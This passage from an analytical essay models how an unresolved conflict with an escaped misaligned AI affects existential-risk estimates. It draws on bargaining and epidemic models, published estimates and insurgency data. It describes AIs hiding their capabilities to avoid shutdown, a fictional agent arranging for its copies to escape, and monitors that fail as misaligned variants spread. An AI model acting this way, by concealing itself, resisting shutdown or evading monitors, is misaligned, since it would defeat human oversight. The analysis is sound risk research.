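The rates could change from year to year, for instance if either side learns from the fight or runs short of something it needs. There is then no simple formula, but the risk of losing can still be calculated by multiplying, for each year, the chance that the conflict has lasted that long by the chance of losing in that year, and adding up the results.

Suppose the annual chances are again 10 per cent for elimination and 5 per cent for defeat. If both stay constant, humans eventually lose 33 per cent of the time. If the chance of elimination falls by a tenth of its value each year while the chance of defeat stays constant, they lose 52 per cent of the time. If only the chance of defeat falls at that rate, they lose 22 per cent of the time. If both fall, humans lose 26 per cent of the time and win 53 per cent, and the other 21 per cent of conflicts never end. Conflicts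 that never end are impossible while the rates are constant and above zero, and occur only if both sides lose the ability to finish the war.

A modest drift in the rates can therefore matter as much as a large error in their starting values. A forecaster who estimated both rates perfectly in the first year could still be wrong about who was more likely to win.

Differences between conflicts cause a similar problem even if no single conflict changes. Suppose the chance of defeat is always 5 per cent a year, but half of all possible adversaries are easy to remove, with a 25 per cent chance of elimination each year, and half are hard, with a 1 per cent chance. Putting the average chance of elimination, 13 per cent, into the formula gives a 28 per cent chance of eventual defeat. The correct figure is 50 per cent, because humans lose a sixth of the easy conflicts and five sixths of the hard ones.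 The easy conflicts also end sooner, so about 95 per cent of those still running after ten years are hard. The observed rate of elimination would therefore fall even though no adversary had become harder to remove.

*SafetyDrift* reports a version of this problem in real data. Agents in a "mild" state seemed more likely to commit a violation later than agents in a "critical" state. Part of the reason was that the mild states came mostly from research and communication tasks, all of which ended in violations. After the paper separated the tasks by type, the critical states were more dangerous, as expected. Separating types of adversary would be harder, since a government would have only one conflict to learn from.

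### What happens to the headline figure

Most published estimates of AI risk are single percentages. A hypothetical example shows how much an unresolved conflict can change such an estimate. In this example, the chance of an AI disaster is 10 per cent. Of these disasters, 40 per cent end in quick recovery, 30 per cent end in quick and permanent loss, and 30 per cent remain unresolved.

Quick losses contribute 3 percentage points to existential risk. Unresolved conflicts have a further 3 per cent probability and could end in recovery or loss. With the same disasters and the same probabilities, the existential risk is 3 per cent if all unresolved conflicts count as recoveries and 6 per cent if they all count as losses. It is 4 per cent under the two-exit model with the original rates, because humans lose a third of these conflicts.

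A deadline complicates the estimate further. The table applies different rates to the unresolved conflicts and compares the risk that materialises within ten years of the disaster with the risk that materialises eventually.

| Chance of elimination per year | Chance of defeat per year | Average length | Unresolved after ten years | Existential risk counted at ten years | Existential risk eventually |
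|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 6.7 years | 20% | 3.8% | 4% |
| 5% | 10% | 6.7 years | 20% | 4.6% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 67 years | 86% | 3.1% | 4% |
| 0% | 0.5% | 200 years | 95% | 3.1% | 6% |

The deadline hardly affects the estimate for fast conflicts, but it excludes most of the danger from slow ones, which would probably include an endemic state or a stalemate. It also makes the last two rows look the same after ten years, although one is eventually twice as dangerous as a count of quick losses would suggest.

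In this example, the choice of how to count an unresolved conflict changes the estimate by at most a factor of two. Other disagreements about AI risk are much larger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, participants who were concerned about AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while sceptical participants put it at 0.12 per cent. The counting choice matters more when comparing estimates that are already close together, or when estimating how much risk comes after the first response.

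### How published estimates would count it

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the danger into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, with a deadline of 2070:

1. it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand the value of power (65 per cent);
2. people have strong incentives to build them (80 per cent);
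3. systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy (40 per cent);
4. some deployed systems do seek such power, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total (65 per cent);
5. this scales up to "permanently disempowering" nearly all of humanity (40 per cent);
6. the result is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

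The product is about 5 per cent, an estimate Carlsmith raised to over 10 per cent in May 2022. He considered the original figure tentative, and reported that low and high inputs gave results from about 1 to 40 per cent.

A war still running in 2070 would probably satisfy the fourth premise but not the fifth, since humans would still be fighting. The probabilities of the first four premises multiply to 13.5 per cent. Of that, 5.4 points are cases that end in permanent disempowerment, and the other 8.1 points cover every other outcome, from an AI that engineers shut down within a week to a conflict in its twentieth year. On this reading, Carlsmith's estimate groups unfinished conflicts with recoveries. If a quarter of those 8.1 points were unfinished conflicts and humans went on to lose a third of them, the total would rise by roughly 0.6 points. This is less than the percentage point or two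 that Carlsmith would add for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit the premises, and he notes that a later deadline would also raise the figure.

Carlsmith did consider the possibility of unresolved conflict. He imagines an AI with too many back-up copies to destroy without something like shutting down the internet, or one with weapons that would make continued conflict extremely destructive. Humans might then compromise with the AI, or confine it to some limited domain, and share power. He calls these scenarios strange to imagine and does not analyse them in depth, but he considers them dire. He also doubts that they would be stable, because an AI with long-term goals would still exist and have reasons to keep adding to its power. In the two-exit model, he suspects that $l$ would not stay small.

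Small changes in a premise's wording can change whether a case meets it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the argument with the problem scaling to the "full disempowerment of humanity" and omits the word "permanently". If AI systems took complete control in 2068 and people won it back in 2075, that would meet this version of the premise but not Carlsmith's original. The next premise, that the disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe, would then have to rule the case out. An ordinary contested state meets neither version, because humans who still hold the ports and the power grid are not fully disempowered.

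In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asked them how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The question set no date by which the outcome had to occur, so a careful respondent should include every war that humans would eventually lose. The share of such wars is $l/(l+r)$ in the model, and in this respect the question is better than Carlsmith's. But without a date, nobody can show that an optimistic answer is wrong while humans are still in charge. The question also does not settle whether a permanent truce with a ban on large computers would be "severe" enough to count.

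Some surveys do set a time limit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a mean of 14.4 per cent for extinction within 100 years, from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. This figure leaves out disempowerment, so subtracting it from 16.2 per cent does not give the risk after the first century. It would also exclude a war that people were losing in the hundredth year, as long as some of them were still alive.

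Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question word for word to 241 language models in November. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and nine in ten answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent for the same share of the researchers' answers. Kauk thinks the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, and 18 per cent of their explanations referred to experts, surveys, forecasters or the like, so their agreement is not evidence that the question is clear. Most of the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause, but they had no way to answer that control might be lost and still in dispute.

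*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used a version of the question that added an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer among 89 people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 rose from the 40 to 60 per cent range before the talk to the 60 to 80 per cent range afterwards. Kestin and Soares list the added instruction among several reasons why these answers are so much higher than the researchers', along with the audience's choice to attend a talk on this danger. The instruction may matter even more for estimates that include a persistent adversary. It describes what happens before a disaster, but respondents could easily take it to mean that governments don't intervene afterwards either. In the model, that would amount to setting $r$ close to zero, and nearly every long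 conflict would end in defeat.

Forecasting platforms need questions that someone can settle, so they tend to ask about death tolls. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) asks whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95 per cent or more. The question closes at the end of 2099. A conflict still under way then would count as a "no" unless the population had already fallen that far, regardless of who was winning. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a more recent figure from the same platform: as of March 2026, users put extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. It compares this with Ord's one in six, which it describes as a probability of human extinction. Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes other than extinction, so some of the difference between the two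 numbers comes from what they measure.

The people who ran the adversarial collaboration wanted a definition close to Ord's, but could not find satisfactory criteria for when a dystopia had become unrecoverable or when humanity's potential had been lost. The criteria they chose instead were easier to check but left a lot out. Under them, AI systems could take over the world by force, kill hundreds of millions of people and leave many others alive without the outcome counting as an existential catastrophe. An unfinished takeover will also fall outside the definition, since even a completed one can.

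Informal estimates have the opposite problem. "P(doom)" is a common shorthand for someone's guess at the chance that AI causes a catastrophe of this kind. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. A contested state might meet the last of these definitions early in the conflict. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists guesses ranging from less than 0.01 per cent to 99.9 per cent, and warns that the people who made them do not all mean the same thing by "doom". Two people on that list could expect exactly the same future and still give different numbers if one counted a long war as doom and the other did not.

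A forecasting question can be settled by a panel's judgment instead of a death toll. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of AI experts who, in 2025, predicted what share of the panel would later judge each of several scenarios the closest match to AI progress by 2030. On average they expected 23 per cent to choose the "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported this as an ordinary probability, then reworded its report after critics objected. The question was not about disasters, but the method would suit an unfinished conflict, because a panel can split 60 to 40 over whether humans have lost control, whereas a yes-or-no question must resolve to yes or no. However, forecasters would then be predicting opinion, and experts in the middle of a war might be badly informed about who was winning it.

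A forecaster could also give three numbers for any deadline: the chance that humans have already lost for good, the chance that a conflict is still going on, and the chance that humans would eventually lose such a conflict. In the worked example, at ten years and with the original rates, these are 3.8 per cent, 0.6 per cent and one third. Multiplying the last two and adding the first gives the earlier single figure of 4 per cent. Readers who disagree about how an endemic AI or a stalemate is likely to end can then change only the third number.

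## Models of when a conflict settles instead of ending

Forecasters who split a forecast into three numbers still have to guess how a long conflict would end. The chains they might use take the yearly chances of victory and defeat as inputs, so these chains cannot explain why two sides would stop fighting or why the number of surviving copies would level off. Two older kinds of model can explain these outcomes. Bargaining models of war, from political science, show when two sides that could go on fighting would do better to stop, as in a stalemate. Contagion models, from the study of disease, show when an infection settles at a steady level even though people keep removing it, as in an endemic state.

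### Bargaining instead of fighting

War destroys things that both sides want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that both sides would therefore have done better to agree beforehand on whatever result the war produced. A good explanation of war has to show what stopped them from agreeing.

In his model, two sides divide something worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, but each side also loses something in the fighting. Suppose humans have a 0.6 chance of beating an AI in a war over the world's computing power, and each side would lose 0.1 in the war. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the humans and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the AI. Any settlement that gives humans between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better than war for both sides, because it leaves the AI more than 0.3.

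This bargaining range runs from $p-c_H$ to $p+c_A$, where $p$ is the humans' chance of winning and $c_H$ and $c_A$ are the two sides' costs. Its width is the total cost of the war. Changing the odds shifts the range but does not close it, so a weak side can usually still get a settlement, though a worse one.

Fearon assumed that the sides can divide whatever they are fighting over, or compensate each other for it. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that a deal exists even if they can't. Two sides that both wanted the same power grid could draw lots for it, with the same odds of winning as in a war, and avoid the damage of fighting. But the loser of the draw could still start the war.

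The model can apply to an AI even without talks. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, notes that it is enough for an AI to act as if it had preferences and for each side to affect how well the other does. The stalemate over the power grids was a bargain in this sense, although nobody had signed anything. An AI that copied itself whatever the consequences would be more like a hurricane, which nobody bargains with.

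The philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, published online in *AI & Society* in July 2025, applies Fearon's model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. It leaves out much weaker systems because they pose little risk, and much stronger ones because the model has nothing to add about such one-sided conflicts. The scope still includes a swarm of identical copies or a guerrilla campaign by AIs with no government of their own. Within these limits, Goldstein thinks war is a serious danger, and he traces it to information failures, power shifts and missing focal points.

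### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose the humans still put their chance of winning at 0.6, but the AI puts its own at 0.7. The humans will accept no less than 0.5 of what is in dispute and the AI no less than 0.6, so no division satisfies both. This happens whenever the two estimates add up to more than 1 plus the two sides' combined losses from fighting, which are 0.2 here.

Goldstein gives many reasons to expect such disagreements. Nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice benchmark into a chance of winning a war. There are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and familiar weapons might not work, since biological weapons, for example, don't affect computers. People and AI systems might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Some human decision-makers may regard any AI as a docile tool. If so, they will put the human chance of winning at 1 and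 see nothing to bargain about.

Fearon argues that ignorance explains a conflict only if the two sides also have a reason to hide what they know or lie about it. Otherwise they could tell each other. One of his examples is Japan in 1904, which had a much better army than Russia believed but could not prove this without revealing how it planned to fight. An AI with hidden access to a power grid would have a similar problem. It could prove the access by blacking out a city, but engineers would then look for the way in and close it.

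An AI might also conceal its strength to avoid being shut down. In one of Mohseni's models, humans would halt a highly capable AI if they knew what it could do. If highly capable AIs lose little enough by hiding their capability and are not too common, all of them hide it in equilibrium, including aligned ones. Humans could then not use tests to tell which systems are strong or which are misaligned. Humans bargaining with such an AI would tend to overestimate their own chances, whereas a state that bluffs usually wants its enemy to be too pessimistic about its chances.

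Disagreement probably explains why a conflict starts better than why it lasts. Powell points out that after a few years of civil war the two sides usually know each other's strength and tactics well, yet many keep fighting. An AI that kept changing could make such knowledge out of date, so disagreement might explain a long conflict with an AI better than it explains a long guerrilla war. Knowing more can also make war likelier. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better to keep the peace, which would help if both sides were too optimistic. But better measurement might also convince a government that it could not live with this adversary.

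### Limits that both sides can recognise

Two sides that fail to avoid a war may still limit it. Goldstein illustrates the choice with a game. Each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one limits its fighting, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore does best by matching what the other does. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to show restraint too.

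*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses a similar game, in which humans either trust an AI or pre-empt it, and the AI either cooperates or fights. The game has a peaceful equilibrium and a violent one, but the peaceful one disappears if the AI's net incentive to confront humans is zero or positive.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies settle on conspicuous limits, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Neither side has to propose these focal points, because each can see them and expects the other to see them too. Goldstein worries that focal points mostly depend on symmetry. One army spares the other's cities partly to protect its own, but an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, and its data centres may stand in the middle of human cities. He suggests that humans could create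 some symmetry by giving AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or by publishing a list of the computing cluster they would destroy in return for an attack on each human city.

Fearon was sceptical of this kind of explanation even for states. He thought that if coordination were the only obstacle, two governments should be able to resolve it by talking. That might also hold for an AI that can communicate, but the sides would still need a rule whose violation both could recognise, such as "no copies in the power grid". A cap of 5,000 copies would be a poor rule because nobody can count the copies, and it is hard to see why anyone would go to war over one copy above the limit.

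### A truce with an adversary that is getting stronger

Now suppose the odds are no longer fixed, and the humans' chance of winning falls from 0.6 now to 0.3 from the next period onwards because the AI is improving. Each period counts for three quarters as much as the one before, so all later periods together count three times as much as the present one. A war decides the conflict permanently, and its damage lasts, so each side loses 0.1 in every period.

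If the humans fight now, they can expect 0.5 in this period and every later one, worth 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 in total. If they keep the peace, the AI can give them at most 1 in this period, which is everything. After that, their chance of winning a war is 0.3, so they will accept 0.2 per period, and the AI has no reason to offer more. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, and the humans do better by attacking. In Fearon's own version, each side bears the cost of war only once, which makes war worth 2.3 and peace about 1.8.

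The AI would rather avoid this war too. If it could bind itself to leave the humans slightly more than a third in every later period, they would prefer peace, and the AI would still get nearly 2.0 instead of the 1.2 it can expect from fighting. But it cannot make that promise credible, because it will do better by breaking it once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In Fearon's model, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, and he stresses that it need not fear being attacked.

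How far the odds must shift before peace fails depends on who makes the later offers. If the AI always offers the minimum, peace fails once the humans' later chance of winning drops below 43 per cent. But the AI might offer them as much as it could without preferring war. If their later chance were 30 per cent, that offer would be 0.4, which would make peace worth 2.2 and preserve the truce. Powell's general condition allows for such generous offers, and with these numbers it rules out a peaceful bargain only if the humans' chance falls below about 23 per cent.

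The speed of the shift in power also matters. Suppose the humans' chance of winning a war falls from 0.6 to 0.3 in six steps of five points, and the AI offers them just enough each time to prevent an attack. It can keep the peace by leaving the humans 65 per cent in the first period, five points less in each of the next five, and 20 per cent from then on. Neither side attacks, but the humans end up with the same 20 per cent as after the sudden drop. This agrees with Powell's finding that *large, rapid* shifts in power cause war. It also means that a stalemate can turn into disempowerment through a series of settlements, each of which the humans were right to accept.

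Goldstein expects AI to cause large, rapid shifts in the balance of power. AI systems tend to improve as developers use more data and computing power, and some abilities appear suddenly. AI systems may also speed up the development of their successors. A stalemate is therefore hard to maintain with an AI that can keep improving. Rapid improvement gives humans a reason to attack before the AI becomes too strong, which in turn gives the AI a reason to strike first. Even slow improvement steadily worsens the terms of the truce for humans.

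The sides might try to bargain over the AI's self-improvement. Goldstein doubts that they would find a compromise, because allowing the AI a little self-improvement gives it a little more power, and an off-switch takes power away. Fearon analysed disputes of this type, in which each concession strengthens the side that receives it. Powell reports that the two sides never fight as long as power changes smoothly with each concession. The stronger side gains one concession after another, each too small for its opponent to start a war over. If one more concession would suddenly make the stronger side much stronger, however, its opponent might well fight to prevent it.

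### When standing still hurts

None of this requires the stalemate to be painful, but I. William Zartman, who studied how negotiations begin, thought pain was essential. In *Ripeness*, Zartman (2000) contrasts the older view that a settlement depends on the substance of the proposals with his own focus on when the parties are ready to consider any proposal. According to Zartman (2007), in *Negotiation and Conflict Management*, they must perceive a "mutually hurting stalemate", which pushes them into talks, and a way out, which draws them towards a solution. A catastrophe that is imminent or only just avoided helps them perceive the stalemate. Talks may not follow even when the parties perceive both the stalemate and a way out.

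An AI adversary might not meet the condition that the stalemate hurts both sides. Humans would live with the threat of blackouts and pay for constant vigilance, but a copy of the AI stored as an inactive file loses nothing by waiting and may gain if computers get cheaper. Defenders could make waiting worse for the AI by restricting its access to chips and electricity.

But a painful stalemate can also lead to war. Fearon's model leaves out the cost of standing guard, and Powell shows that including it can make fighting preferable even if the odds of winning never change. In the original example, war costs the two sides 0.2 in total. If guarding against each other costs them more than that in every period, and the winner of a war could stop paying for guards, then no division leaves both sides better off than war. The cost that Zartman hoped would lead the sides to negotiate could therefore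 lead them to try to eliminate each other instead. Which they choose may depend on whether they can see a way out.

A blog post on Astral Codex Ten, from when GPT-4 was a leading model, describes a possible deal in which governments or AI companies would reward misaligned AIs that turned themselves in, for example with their own data centre and free electricity. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, was less worried that the AIs would refuse than that humans would break the deal. A frightened public might not let a known misaligned AI keep running, and an AI that could predict this would stay hidden.

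A truce is also fragile when whoever attacks first gains an advantage. Suppose the humans win with chance 0.75 if they strike first but only 0.5 if the AI does. Striking first is then worth 0.65 to the humans and 0.4 to the AI. These total more than 1, so no division can give both sides that much. Cyberattacks that work only once could create such an advantage. Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage often causes wars between states by itself, and thought it more likely to narrow the range of possible settlements. When the range is narrow, a small misjudgement about the other side is enough to start a war.

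### Infection, cleaning and reinfection

Bargaining models treat the AI as a single party making one decision. For scattered copies on badly maintained servers, it may be more useful to ignore strategy and count infected machines. In the standard model, which epidemiologists call SIS (susceptible, infected, susceptible), every machine is either clean or infected, and a cleaned machine can be infected again. This suits an AI that keeps finding new ways into the same computers. If cleaning made a machine permanently immune, the AI would eventually run out of machines to infect.

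Let $i$ be the infected share of the vulnerable machines. Each infected machine would infect $\beta$ others a day if all the others were clean, but only $1-i$ of its attempts reach a clean machine. Defenders clean a fraction $\gamma$ of the infected machines each day. The infected share therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{di}{dt}=\beta i(1-i)-\gamma i.$$

The infected share $i$ stops changing when $\beta(1-i)=\gamma$, where $\beta$ is the rate of spreading and $\gamma$ is the rate of cleaning. This gives $i = 1-\gamma/\beta$. If cleaning is faster than spreading, this value is negative and the infection dies out. The table shows the results for an AI that spreads at 0.3 a day.

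| Cleaning rate per day | Long-run infected share | What happens when few machines are infected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | Infections double about every 3.5 days |
| 0.25 | 17% | Infections double about every 14 days |
| 0.35 | 0% | Infections halve about every 14 days |

If defenders clean infected machines at a rate of 0.25 a day, the AI remains endemic for as long as they continue at that rate. At 0.35 they eliminate it, although getting from 5,000 infected machines down to the last one takes nearly six months. A team that gave up after three months because the AI was still there would have stopped about halfway through a cleanup that was going to succeed.

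When more machines than usual are infected, fewer clean ones remain for the AI to find, so the number of infections falls back to its steady level. The endemic scenario, in which defenders clean 5,000 machines a month and the AI spreads to 5,000 more, is therefore less precarious than it sounds. With spread at 0.3 and cleaning at 0.25, those figures imply about 670 infected machines at any time, among only 4,000 vulnerable ones. On average, the AI would infect each vulnerable machine more than once a month, so fixing those 4,000 machines properly would do more good than cleaning them repeatedly.

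If a billion machines were vulnerable, an endemic level of a few hundred would be very unlikely in this model, since the rates of cleaning and spreading would have to match to within about one part in a million. But the number could settle at a low level for years if the defenders' budget led them to work harder when infections rose and relax when infections fell. They would be keeping the AI under control, but cutting their effort each time it became rare would also let it survive.

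### Luck and the last few copies

The equation treats the number of infected machines as continuous, but it is really a whole number. When few machines are infected, the outbreak may end because the defenders happen to clean all of them before any infects another. If the rates never change, this is certain to happen eventually, but the average wait rises steeply with the number of vulnerable machines. With a spread rate of 0.3 and a cleaning rate of 0.25, a standard approximation gives an average of about a year and a half for 200 vulnerable machines, about twenty years for 400, and over 100,000 years for 1,000, so an endemic AI can outlast everyone fighting it even if it is certain to disappear eventually.

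In the two-exit model, the chance of elimination is about 5 per cent a year when 400 machines are vulnerable. Halving that number raises the chance more than tenfold, even with no improvement in finding copies.

The count leaves out stored copies, which must also be removed to eliminate the AI. When somebody restores an infected backup, the new outbreak starts from a single machine and dies out by luck with probability $\gamma/\beta$, which is five in six at a cleaning rate of 0.25. After ten such accidents, there is an 84 per cent chance that at least one outbreak has taken hold. Faster cleaning helps even while the AI seems to be gone, because every new outbreak fails when the rate is above 0.3.

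IBM researchers Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White applied this kind of model to computer viruses in *Directed-Graph Epidemiological Models of Computer Viruses* (1991). The basic equation assumes that any machine can infect any other, but people exchange programs with only some machines, so Kephart and White placed the model on a network of one-way connections and studied it with mathematics and simulations. They concluded that an imperfect defence can still prevent a virus from spreading widely, as long as the infection rate stays below a critical threshold. This is encouraging for defenders against an AI adversary, because they would not need to block every attempt or find every copy on the first try.

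Ten years later, the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani studied networks in which most machines have few connections and a small number of hubs have very many. A hub catches an infection easily and passes it to many other machines, which can reinfect the hub after somebody cleans it. *Epidemic Spreading in Scale-Free Networks* (2001) reported that the threshold vanishes if such a network is infinitely large. An infection can then persist however slowly it spreads, though the infected share may be tiny. Hubs therefore offer another explanation for an AI that stays rare without disappearing, one that doesn't require the rates of cleaning and spreading to match exactly.

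In their approximation, an outbreak persists if the rate of spread along each connection, divided by the cleaning rate, exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the average number of connections per machine divided by the average of the squared number of connections. If every machine has eight connections, the threshold is 8/64, or 0.125. If 99 per cent of machines have four connections and 1 per cent have 400, the average is still about eight, but the threshold drops to about 0.005, so defenders must clean roughly 25 times as fast to end the outbreak.

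Real networks are finite and do have a threshold, though sometimes a very low one. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also showed in 2002 that protecting the hubs first works far better than protecting machines at random. For an AI adversary, the hubs might be cloud providers or the servers that distribute software updates. The AI could identify them as easily as the defenders could, and it would probably attack them first. Contagion models leave out this targeting because infections in them spread at random. They fit scattered, poorly coordinated copies of an AI better than many machines carrying out a single plan.

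### Whether a stronger AI would simply win

The main objection to all of these models is that the two sides would not stay evenly matched for long. An AI that survived the first response might soon be far more capable than the people trying to remove it. A contested, endemic or stalemated conflict would then be at most a brief stage before human defeat.

Both kinds of model support the objection if one accepts its premise. In the contagion model, an AI that spreads at a rate of 3 a day while defenders clean 1 per cent of infected machines a day ends up on over 99 per cent of vulnerable machines, a level that the word "endemic" understates. In the bargaining model, if the humans' chance of winning is 1 per cent and a war would reduce the AI's payoff by only 0.01, the best settlement the humans can hope for is a share of 0.02. Even a short war need not occur, since the humans would do better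 to accept the AI's terms, which could amount to permanent disempowerment.

In Mohseni's paper, humans are the weaker side, and their leverage comes from what the AI still needs from them and the damage they can do if bargaining fails. If they lose enough of this leverage, no deal can keep them as well off as they were before AI. Suppose humans need 30 per cent of all resources to be that well off. Their cooperation accounts for 20 per cent of the AI's output, and a conflict would cost it another 15 per cent. The total is 35 per cent, so an acceptable deal is possible. If the AI's output then grows fivefold while the damage humans can do stays the same, that damage falls to 3 per cent of output. With cooperation still at 20 per cent, the total is 23 per cent, and no such deal is possible unless the AI cares about humans for other reasons. Mohseni assumes, but does not claim to have shown,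 that AI will need humans less as it becomes more capable.

The *Astral Codex Ten* post reaches a similar conclusion from history. It suggests that Native Americans still have some land and rights after losing to European settlers partly because of the damage they could do if anyone tried to take the rest. Humans could protect themselves from AIs in the same way, but the post expects this protection to end when AIs are smarter and faster than humans and run most of the economy. It expects the whole struggle to last three or four years, which is brief by historical standards but still a long emergency. The objection is therefore much stronger against a stalemate that lasts for generations than against a contested state that lasts for two years.

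Aligned AI systems could keep the sides more even by helping humans match the adversary. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, describes such a conflict in its fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). A misaligned AI called Agent-4 learns that its developer may shut it down, arranges for copies to escape and offers itself to governments around the world. With a misaligned Chinese ally, it puts its chance of taking over at about 10 per cent. The two expect that chance to shrink because the United States is using its greater computing power to improve an aligned AI called Elara-3. As the declining side in bargaining terms, the misaligned AIs first try to provoke a war. When that fails, they settle, and the AIs divide outer space among themselves, with Elara-3 getting a quarter to look after for the United States and its allies.

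The settlement also needs a solution to the commitment problem, because Elara-3's side will soon be strong enough to break the agreement. The AIs solve this by building another AI to enforce it, on chips that can run nothing else. Until enough of these chips exist, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. A speed limit on AI development follows. The scenario illustrates how a balance could hold, but it isn't evidence that one would. Kokotajlo commented that events in the scenario were a bit too fast and too optimistic. The settlement isn't a clear victory for humanity. If value is proportional to the amount of space, people have lost three quarters of their future, which is an existential catastrophe under Greaves's 50 per cent threshold but not under the 90 per cent threshold.

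Mohseni's model of competing AI variants shows a weakness in an alliance with aligned AIs. An aligned AI leaves some resources to humans, while a misaligned one keeps everything and can grow faster. Penalties can cancel this advantage. Suppose aligned AIs leave 20 per cent to humans, and monitors catch a misaligned variant half the time and take away 80 per cent of its resources. The expected penalty is then 40 per cent, so misaligned variants die out when they are rare. But if the monitors are drawn from the AI population, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread. With these numbers, misaligned variants take over once they make up more than half the population. If the monitors initially catch only 30 per cent, this threshold drops to one sixth.

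Unlike the contagion model, this one has no steady middle level, because the misaligned share shrinks below the tipping point and grows above it. Using AIs to police other AIs may therefore lead to elimination or defeat, but not to an endemic state. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

Goldstein proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities, and in particular stopping AI systems from improving other AI systems. In the worked example, a cap would keep the peace if it held the humans' chance of winning above 43 per cent, even against an AI that never offered more than the minimum. A cap that bound only law-abiding companies would make matters worse, because the escaped AI could keep improving while the systems that might help contain it stopped improving. Defenders would also have to limit the adversary, presumably by keeping it away from large numbers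 of chips.

The objection and the reply make different assumptions about the surviving AI and the defenses against it. Someone who expects a quick defeat must assume that the AI can pull far ahead despite the search for it, that no aligned system can keep up, and that it soon stops needing human-run factories and power stations. How fast it could pull ahead depends partly on physical limits. Someone who expects a lasting middle state must assume either that people have aligned AIs of comparable strength and can tell which ones are aligned, or that they can enforce a cap on an adversary they have failed to catch. The first condition does not look easy to meet in the scenario, where Agent-4 and Elara-3 tested each other for a week and human scientists could not tell from the results which to trust.

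## Insurgencies, diseases and computer worms that were never eliminated

Lasting states between recovery and defeat are common with adversaries other than AI. Some insurgencies have run for forty years, malaria still kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, and engineers are still removing a computer worm that first appeared in 2008. None of these is much like a misaligned AI, but they provide real data on duration and relapse, which had to be invented for the models.

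### How wars stop

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a research group in Sweden, keeps a long-running record of how armed conflicts end. Kreutz (2010), in *How and when armed conflicts end*, introduced the data, which then covered 1946 to 2005. The version that Kreutz (2021), in *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook*, describes continues to 2019. A conflict is active in any year when fighting between a government and an opponent kills at least 25 people. It ends when a year passes with fewer deaths than that, and Kreutz sorts the endings into six kinds:

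- a peace agreement, which resolves the dispute or a central part of it;
- a ceasefire, which stops the fighting but leaves the dispute unresolved;
- victory for the government;
- victory for the rebels;
- low activity, when the conflict continues below 25 deaths a year;
- the disappearance of one side, for example when several rebel groups merge.

During the Cold War, most civil conflicts ended in victory for one side. Since then, only a small minority have ended that way, and low activity has become the most common ending.

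Low activity is the closest these data come to an endemic state. The Algerian rebel group GIA dropped below the threshold in 2003, so in the data its conflict ended that year. The group still carried out occasional attacks in 2004 and 2005, and by 2010 its remaining members had joined another organisation that was still fighting. Kreutz also warns that the data do not show why violence fell. The army may have been winning, or the rebels may have been reorganising, exploring talks or fighting one another. If killing resumes on the same scale, it counts as a new episode of the old conflict.

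A threshold based on deaths would work badly for an AI that seized ports and payment systems without killing many people directly. An agency could count compromised machines or hours of lost service instead, but a fall in either would be just as hard to interpret, because the AI might be losing or might have stopped doing things that people notice.

*How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki, 2010), a study for the research organisation RAND, is the best source on how long insurgencies last. It examined 89 insurgencies, starting from a list compiled by James Fearon and David Laitin. When the researchers collected the data in 2006, governments had won 28 of the conflicts and insurgents 26, while 19 had ended with mixed outcomes and 16 were still going on, so 39 per cent had no winner. The median length was ten years. These results depend on judgement, since each researcher decided who had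 won the conflicts assigned to them.

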